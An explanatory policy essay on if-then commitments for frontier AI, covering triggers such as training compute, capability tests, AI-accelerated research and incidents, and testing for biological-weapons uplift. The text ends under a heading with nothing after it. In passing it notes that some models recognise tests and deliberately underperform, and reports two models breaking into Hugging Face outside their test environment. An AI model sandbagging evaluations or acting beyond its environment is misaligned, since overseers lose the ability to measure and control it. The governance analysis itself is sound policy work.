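# If-then AI commitments: rules that tighten when AI reaches set capabilities

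## What if-then commitments are, and how they could lead from disclosure to restriction

An if-then commitment is a promise or legal rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has capability X, its developer must hold the model back until safeguards Y are in place. AI companies published the first ones in 2023. Supporters hope that legislatures will write similar conditions into law, so that strict limits apply only once models become dangerous.

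Holden Karnofsky works through one such commitment in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The worry is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment is triggered if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, Karnofsky roughly defines this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He defines a substantial chance as something like more than 10 percent.

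If a model meets that condition, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both conditions are needed because users can often talk a model out of its refusals, which is called jailbreaking, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals entirely. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once there are signs that the capability is close.

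### The parts of a commitment

To bind anyone, a commitment has to settle a condition, a test, a duty, a decision-maker and a penalty.

The condition is usually called a trigger, or a "tripwire" in Karnofsky's paper. A trigger that describes something a model can do is a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats these thresholds as rules about when a risky activity may go ahead. The developer may proceed if the model falls short of the threshold, or if it exceeds the threshold and adequate safeguards exist, so a threshold does not ban a capability.

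The condition is harder to test than its wording suggests. An ideal experiment would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly ask the model questions about biology and chemistry instead. They reason that a model that does badly at this easier task would also fail at the harder one. A good score is less informative, because the model may have memorised similar tasks. Some policies therefore include a buffer between the warning level at which the rule takes effect and the level believed to be dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin.

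The duty can be spelled out precisely or barely at all. In Karnofsky's comparison of company policies from 2024, OpenAI's policy barred the release of any model that still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and further development of any that rated above "high". Google DeepMind's policy listed possible safeguards but did not match them to capability levels, which the company would do case by case.

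Under a voluntary policy, the company also has to declare when the condition has been met. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three positions on who should control these commitments. Some people would leave them voluntary. Others want governments to make companies write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content, which was the approach of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law. A third group wants governments to write the commitments. Transformer favors the second position. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will otherwise ignore their own commitments, and that nobody yet knows enough to fix the details in law.

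The only penalty for breaking a voluntary policy is embarrassment. A law can impose further penalties, and laws can differ in what they punish. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it complies with its own published policy. This would not punish a company that openly adopted a weak policy and followed it.

### Disclosure, conditional duty, restriction

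Laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, vary in strictness. The mildest are disclosure laws, which require a developer to publish what it does about risk but largely let it choose what to do. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is one. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared US state bills with international rules, found that the same few requirements recurred, including a written safety framework, its publication and a risk assessment.

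A conditional duty is an if-then commitment with the force of law. It goes further than disclosure because it sets conditions the developer must meet before it may release a model with a given capability, or even keep it in storage.

An outright restriction applies regardless of a model's test results. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. That was roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time. Under such a cap, a developer could not get permission to train a larger model by improving safeguards.

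At the highest capability levels, a conditional duty can become a restriction. If no one knows how to build the required safeguards, the duty works as a ban until someone does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, acknowledged this in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wrote that for AI capable of causing human extinction or of automating AI research, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

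### Where the idea came from

Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and credited METR with originating the broader approach. METR's page appeared a week later, on 26 September. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its current models at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy, and it required much stricter security. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy implied a temporary pause in training. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by the time Karnofsky wrote. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

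Governments took up if-then commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The text allowed their approaches to "evolve" if they explained the changes publicly. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said they would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside them.

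Bengio had already helped to propose such measures in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. The paper said governments should have powers ready, including the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt their development and deployment, and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. Company if-then commitments would serve as a stopgap until the regulations were complete.

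Karnofsky's paper, which came four months later, set out a timetable for the stopgap. Over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments, and companies that already had them would learn which tests and safeguards worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to matter at the end of that period. Once the practices were mature enough for standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could turn the proven ones into regulation. Karnofsky is not neutral, having disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) a marriage to Anthropic's president and, through it, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

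The forecast was fairly accurate about voluntary commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025. It also noted that most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Regulation is behind the forecast, at least in the United States, where Anthropic's chief executive was still calling for binding legislation in November 2026.

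### The compromise argument

The main political attraction of if-then rules is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. Experts' estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive differ enormously. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that a predefined threshold fixes who must act, and how, "without needing to predict when". In 2023, METR made the case for such rules both to people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The first group could expect the rules to halt development when dangerous capabilities appeared, while the second could expect them to require little more than some testing.

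A little algebra shows how much work the argument does. Let p be the chance that a model with the dangerous capability appears while the rule is in force. Let H be the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, C the cost of the safeguards including any delay, and e the cost of the tests. The rule beats having no rule when

p × (H − C) > e.

Suppose H is 150, C is 50 and e is 1, in any unit. Someone who puts p at 80 percent expects a net gain of 79, and someone who puts it at 5 percent expects a net gain of 4. Both should therefore sign, even though their forecasts differ widely.

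But the tests have to be accurate. Suppose they have a one-in-five chance of raising a false alarm when no dangerous model exists, and a false alarm brings the same loss of 50. The worried person's expected gain then falls to 77, and the sceptic's falls to minus 5.5, so the sceptic rejects the commitment. METR included this condition in its own version of the argument, which holds "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

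The argument also assumes that H is larger than C, and the literature offers little support for this. Karnofsky says he will "provisionally assume" a version of the commitment whose benefits exceed its costs. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point. Anthropic (2023), in its first policy, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example. The two death tolls differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Two people could both endorse a rule against helping novices cause a catastrophe, then find when a model came near the limit that they had different amounts of damage in mind.

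The loss from delay, C, is just as unsettled because it depends on how fast AI advances, which the parties had agreed not to argue about. Suppose the required security takes three years to build. If the capability arrives in ten years, the safeguards are ready and nobody waits. If it arrives in one, the developer must hold its model back for two years while competitors catch up. METR worried about a version of this problem in which cautious developers slow down and reckless ones do not. It proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

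Some people who worry about AI risk have never accepted if-then commitments as a compromise. METR edited its page a month after publishing it because readers feared it would present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the opposite objection, that the commitments could be too restrictive. The only workable safeguard for these models may be not to publish the weights, which would forfeit benefits to research and innovation that Karnofsky thinks are especially large.

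Still, the compromise removes one of the debate's several disputes, the one over dates. This is useful if that dispute is what stops legislatures from acting.

### Two routes from disclosure to restriction

A country that starts with disclosure can reach binding limits in two ways. It can wait for disclosure to produce evidence and then pass a new law. Or it can enact the limits at the outset and have them take effect when a model meets a specified condition.

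Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of waiting for evidence. In June 2025, he urged US lawmakers to write transparency rules instead of freezing state AI laws for ten years, CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. In a proposal the following month, Anthropic argued that disclosure could "give policymakers the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted". It opposed rigid government standards because model-testing methods go out of date within months.

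A year later, Amodei's position had changed. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay, which Axios covered on 10 June 2026 in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei also defended the earlier caution about legislation. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He used Anthropic's own policy as a cautionary example. When the requirements for future models are fixed in advance, he said, the ones that matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

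Amodei's argument is respectable, and he has had to work under such a list, but he also heads a company that the list would bind. He treats the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the decisive evidence, and it isn't clear that anyone needed a disclosure law to learn about that.

The bigger problem with waiting is that legislation takes a long time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report on frontier AI policy in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out in June 2025, and SB 53 took effect the following January. It therefore took one state about fifteen months to get to disclosure. Transformer described a scenario in which a legislature starts work only after a model crosses a tripwire and needs another 24 months, and concluded that the law might come too late. Amodei's essay makes much the same point about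 Congress, and judges the first government actions of 2026 to be "at least a year out of step" with the technology. In November, Amodei (2026) was still proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Enacting the duty in advance removes that delay. This is what Bengio and colleagues meant by policies that trigger automatically. In its pure form, such a policy is a self-executing rule, a legal duty that takes effect when its condition is met, with no new vote or official decision. The legislature debates the duty early, when it binds nobody yet and a sceptic gives up little by voting for it.

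Amodei's objection applies fully here, though, because a duty written years ahead relies on a guess about which safeguards will matter. The California report sensibly recommends mechanisms to update thresholds over time, and to replace the metric itself if necessary. But these mechanisms give someone the power to change the trigger, and companies will lobby whoever holds it.

### How a rule enacted in advance can fail

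The simplest failure is that nobody ever declares the condition met. Something similar has already happened under voluntary policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk under its framework, which led to deployment safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at hacking, completing a long simulated network attack in six out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Yet it triggered nothing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic did limit access to Mythos Preview, but at its own discretion. A statute with the same gap would not have been triggered by the event that persuaded Amodei to ask for binding law.

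Even a well-chosen condition can fail to trigger if the rule requires proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies might not have added these safeguards if they had waited for proof of danger.

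A second danger is that the condition is met on time but the duty it triggers is weak or late. In 2023 Anthropic had not yet written its safeguards for level 4 and promised only to write them before it reached level 3. Protection against theft of the model weights is slow to build, since a single weak point can defeat the other protections. The response time, from when a model reaches the warning level to when the new safeguards are in force, is therefore critical. Even Karnofsky does not expect if-then commitments to be ready if AI advances fast enough.

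Those bound by a rule may also get it rewritten before it restricts them. When Anthropic introduced its policy, it said that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary" and required its board to approve any change. It revised the policy substantially in 2026. A statute is harder to change, which is the main reason to prefer one. But a legislature can amend or postpone its own law, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a valuable model is about to reach the capability threshold.

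## What can set off the stricter rule: compute, capabilities, speed of progress or incidents

Companies will want to rewrite the stricter rule, so it needs a trigger they cannot easily dispute. The four main candidates are the amount of computing used to build a model, what the model can do, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and harm that has already happened. The triggers that are easiest to check are either loosely connected to the danger or met only after harm has occurred.

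### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the extra duties for such models include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

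Proposals for international agreements go further and use compute to decide what to ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them and found four that gave numbers. Their prohibitions start at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Both ranges span a factor of a thousand, which suggests that the numbers reflect each proposer's caution more than any measurement of danger.

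Compute is especially useful as a trigger because it is the only one that can apply before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how big a training run will be before starting it, and the US order required companies to report their plans. However, the developer holds the data, and regulators have mostly had to trust its figures.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold that only a few giant models could reach therefore soon applies to ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic'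 AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms.

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Raising the threshold would make this problem worse.

The size of the problem depends on how fast the requirement falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model equal to today's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model will need

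10<sup>25</sup> ÷ g<sup>t</sup> FLOP

after t years. People often illustrate this with a threefold annual fall, which gives 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years. Recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the central figure at about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, guessed tenfold once all forms of training count, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

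| Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3-fold (the usual illustration) | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |

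If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will fall to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year. If it falls fiftyfold a year, that will take about seven months.

These estimates are shaky, as Epoch AI acknowledges of its own. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives one reason to expect a slower fall. It attributed most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In its experiments, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If future gains work the same way, developers with small budgets will benefit less. But the paper extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude,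 so it offers little reassurance.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the compute needed to match a given level of ability may be falling faster, perhaps 60-fold a year. It tracked the model that had matched each level with the least compute so far, and its estimate rests partly on the author's subjective weights. Regulators should still care about this kind of catching up, because a compute threshold fails when a follower reproduces a dangerous ability with too little compute to trigger it. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds have to keep falling, and may stop working if a single consumer chip becomes enough to train a dangerous model.

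Thresholds on training compute also leave out the computing done when people use a model, which can improve its answers by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does more computing at use. Training compute has already been a poor way to rank real models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

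A developer can stay under a compute threshold in several ways. Besides using a lot of compute when the model runs, Ansari lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding an already trained model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's abilities with 3 percent of the compute.

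### Capabilities

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on the dangerous ability itself, regardless of how the developer produced it or how cheaply. The difficulty is deciding which abilities to include, and companies published their first lists without explaining how they chose the abilities.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing a capability as a trigger. The capability should correspond to a plausible way of causing harm. The safeguards it requires should be hard to build, since developers can adopt easy ones straight away. Without those safeguards, the capability should pose a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Its description should be specific enough to guide a test, and it should be something that might emerge fairly soon.

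The damage criterion excludes more than it might seem to. AI could make fraud far easier, for instance, but Karnofsky expects that banks would respond to the first incidents before losses became catastrophic. Six candidates survived:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top expert team in 2023;
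- raising such a state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws;
- dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion, such as the cost per vote changed;
- doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerating AI progress.

Karnofsky presented these triggers as a rough sketch, and was least sure that the two hacking triggers met the damage criterion. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Damage estimates made in advance seem to be a poor way to predict which threshold will matter first.

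The wording of a threshold matters almost as much as the choice of ability. Karnofsky quotes early versions of three companies' biological thresholds, which the companies published between late 2023 and mid-2024. Google's covered "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", compared with other means. OpenAI's covered "meaningfully improved assistance" that let someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat. Anthropic's covered access that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

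OpenAI's wording was the easiest of these to test, because it described both the person and the result. Anthropic's gave the clearest baseline but named neither a user nor a task. All three depended on an adverb that each company would interpret for itself. Karnofsky's version is more precise, because it specifies the novice's resources and chance of success.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those documents, but precision was still a problem in September 2025. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) found that only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous abilities. Even xAI had not said which scores would trigger a response.

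To leave less room for interpretation, Karnofsky would pair each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could practically run. For a weapons trigger, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should act as though it had the dangerous ability, because no harder test would be practical.

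Capability triggers give later warning than compute triggers do, because someone has to build the model before anyone can test it. The developer also decides who else may test it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the US and UK government institutes were then testing models only before public release, so a company could use a more dangerous model internally without the institutes knowing. A developer can also test half-heartedly, and some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

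The thresholds slowly become outdated. The danger from a model that helps novices make weapons depends partly on how easily they can buy the materials, so tighter control of DNA synthesis could make an old threshold too strict. A new kind of attack could also make the list of thresholds incomplete.

### How large a buffer to leave

Building safeguards and testing both take time, so the rule has to take effect before a model reaches the dangerous level. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government AI project, recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that halt development.

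Developers have usually measured the distance in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. In their early frameworks, OpenAI planned to retest at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests, or a model could go from below the warning level to above the dangerous one without being tested in between.

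It must also leave time to respond. If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, tests come at every k-fold increase and the safeguards take R years to put in place, the buffer B should satisfy

B ≥ k × G<sup>R</sup>.

Fivefold growth in training compute and a tenfold gain in efficiency each year make G about 50. Anthropic's first policy set a fourfold interval between tests and a sixfold safety margin. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, leaving a 1.5-fold margin. At this pace, that margin lasts about five weeks. Allowing six months for safeguards would require a margin of about 28-fold.

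Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which would require a 10,000-fold buffer. A rule with a buffer that large would apply to models that are nowhere near dangerous, and sceptics would stop supporting it because of the false alarms. So a buffer can reasonably cover the last stage of preparation, but slow work, such as protecting a model from foreign spies, has to start without waiting for a trigger.

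The formula oversimplifies the choice because it assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, whereas some abilities appear abruptly. Any error in the tests also calls for extra margin.

### Speed of progress

A rule could also respond to the growth rate itself. If AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI, progress could outrun every buffer set at the old pace.

The most specific proposal comes from *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson 2025), a rough research note from the nonprofit Forethought. It sets the danger threshold at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve its training requirements every year would then halve them every four months, an eightfold gain in a year without extra hardware. Davidson guesses that tripling the pace would require AI that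 can automate more than 75 percent of AI research tasks.

A company reaches the warning level when it progresses at twice the old speed, making three years' worth of progress in eighteen months, and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period makes a lucky run less likely to trigger the warning, and Davidson proposes that companies measure progress every two months. Surveys and randomised trials, in which some staff work without the AI, would help show whether AI is the cause. At the warning level, the company should pause unless it already has strong protections, including security against state-backed thieves and outside approval for high-stakes decisions.

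A buffer between double and triple speed helps only if progress accelerates gradually. Davidson adds a capability test in case it doesn't. If a model cannot do, say, five of ten basic research tasks on its own, the company can reasonably rule out a sudden jump. If the model passes, the company should pause and investigate.

Davidson also proposes "speed limits". A company would work out how fast it could advance while still having time to repeat its tests, consult outsiders and hear from whistleblowers, then promise not to go faster. A public limit might reassure rivals that they need not rush. But the company could exceed its limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or write a new policy with a higher one. A speed limit would therefore do little to restrain companies in a close race, when it would matter most.

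A more basic weakness is that the rule measures progress against the company's earlier pace, which is uncertain. Suppose a company's training becomes a hundred times as efficient over eighteen months. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year, that is more than four years' worth of progress and well past the warning level. If it had been growing tenfold a year, that is two years' worth and below the warning level. Outsiders do not know the earlier pace to within a factor of several, and the company, which has better data, has an incentive to overstate it.

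Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found no agreed measure of the automation of AI research, and noted that developers each publish different statistics. The paper models what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with fixed hardware and staff. AI must take over more kinds of research task and do more research per unit of computing, and the rate of return on each must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency estimate. Efficiency is therefore the likelier bottleneck, and better data on it would resolve more of the uncertainty than data on everything else combined. A trigger based only on how much of a company's code AI writes would not measure efficiency.

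Clymer and colleagues offer a simpler definition, under which AI does most of a company's research once losing the AI would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. But the company can only guess whether that is true, because it will never try either one, and they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

An alternative is to watch the whole industry. The Capability Surge Index, which Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts from banking regulation, would tighten requirements on all leading developers when capabilities surge and relax them in calmer periods. Its main ingredient is a score for each model m:

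ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) multiplies effective training compute (C) by the model's autonomy (A) and its reach into other systems (R), with A and R on scales from 0 to 1. Mehta's example is an internal research agent with C = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the regulator uses the top of the plausible ranges for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest controls. Withholding information can therefore lead to stricter controls, a good feature that other triggers could copy.

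The index has no formula. Mehta describes it as the recent rate of change in the leading developers' combined ECAR, supplemented by capability-threshold crossings and trends in standard tests. Officials would have to respond to it publicly but could decide what to do, so the index would not tighten the rules automatically. Companies would find it harder to time a release around a moving average than around a fixed threshold. But the average lags, so Mehta would let a capability test result trigger tighter controls at once.

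The scaling of A is a problem, however, because it compares each model with the most autonomous system so far. If every leading model became much more autonomous at the same time, they would all still score close to 1, so A, the main component of the index, would not register the kind of surge the index is meant to detect.

### Incidents

A rule that tightens only after actual harm avoids most of these measurement problems, because a break-in or a poisoning is a definite event that victims, journalists and insurers may know about, as well as the developer. Proving that AI was responsible can be harder.

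In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission gained powers to demand access to models only on 2 August, days after the incident, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

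Even an undisputed incident may reach the regulator late and indirectly. A developer can delay its report, describe the event as a harmless test failure, or monitor its models so loosely that it finds little to report. Clear definitions help: one of Mehta's warning signals, for example, is triggered when the same method of bypassing refusals works on two or more companies' systems within a reporting period.

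The delay matters more for some harms than for others. Fraud tends to begin with small losses, so tightening the rule after the first of them may be early enough. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident could itself be catastrophic. A damage trigger set at Karnofsky's lower figure of $10 billion would tighten the rule only after an attack on the scale of NotPetya, the 2017 malware outbreak. Incident triggers therefore work best when they count near misses. They can also reveal dangers that nobody had listed, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends reporting systems for harms that appear after release.

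### Combining a cheap proxy with a capability test

| Trigger | What it measures | Who holds the data | How early it warns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in training | Developer; sometimes its cloud provider | Before training | Efficiency gains, distillation and computing at use keep dangerous models under the line; growth pushes ordinary ones over it |
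| Capabilities | Success at a dangerous task, or an easier stand-in | Developer and any testers it admits | Once a model exists | Vague wording, weak testing, dangers missing from the list |
| Speed of progress | Pace of AI research against a past baseline | Almost entirely the developer | Possibly before other dangers, if acceleration is gradual | Disputed baseline or cause; sudden jumps |
| Incidents | Harm or near misses | Victims, developer, press | After the event | Late or missing reports; disputed cause |

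Compute and capability tests have nearly opposite faults, which is a good reason to use them together. Compute is easy to check and available early, but it is a poor measure of danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but thorough ones are too expensive to run on every model. A rule can use compute to decide which developers' models need testing, and the test results to decide what safeguards those models need. Ansari similarly concludes that compute is useful for picking out models to examine but not enough to serve as a whole regime.

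Testing models before requiring safeguards can save a lot. At the earlier illustrative costs of 50 per model for safeguards and 1 for testing, if thirty models pass the compute line and two are dangerous, requiring safeguards for all thirty costs 1,500. Testing all thirty and requiring safeguards only for the dangerous two costs 130, provided the tests identify them correctly. Since wrongly including a harmless model now costs 1 instead of 50, the line can be set much lower, and letting it get slightly out of date does less harm.

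The EU already partly follows this design, because crossing its threshold triggers duties to assess risk rather than a ban. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio and other experts want the threshold revised and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. These changes would bring the Act closer to this design. However, staffing limits how low the threshold can go. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, by Stan's count, and tens of models were expected to need its attention.

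Even a low threshold for training compute misses small models that become dangerous through distillation or by using a lot of compute when they run. The rule therefore needs other triggers for testing, such as unusually high scores on public benchmarks or a very large number of users. Tests should be more frequent when progress is faster. A serious incident should also trigger testing of the model involved, however little compute was used to train it.

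## Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold

If-then commitments depend on the capability test giving the right answer. Help with biological weapons is a good threshold to examine because researchers have tested for it in several ways, from short sets of questions to an eight-week laboratory trial, and their results conflict.

### From the ideal experiment to the quiz

In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without it. The experiment would measure how often the novices with the model succeed and how much better they do than the control group. The comparison matters because if a quarter of each group succeeded, the model would have added no danger.

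Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes two substitutes that still involve people. In one, novices work in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon but use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. This tests whether people can act on a model's advice with real equipment and living cells, but not whether they could obtain the dangerous material or work with it successfully.

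In the other experiment, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service. This shows where novices get stuck and whether expert advice gets them past those points, though it doesn't test any existing model. If novices failed even with an expert's help, the threat itself would look doubtful. Researchers can also turn the chat transcripts into quick automatic tests, for example by checking whether a model diagnoses a problem from a photograph as well as the expert did.

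Question sets are the quickest option, and developers can rerun them on every new model. They measure knowledge, and novices score much higher on them with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy across several sets from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one virology test, their average score rose from 5 percent to 28 percent. If question sets predicted laboratory performance well, a laboratory trial should also have found a large effect.

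### The wet-lab trial

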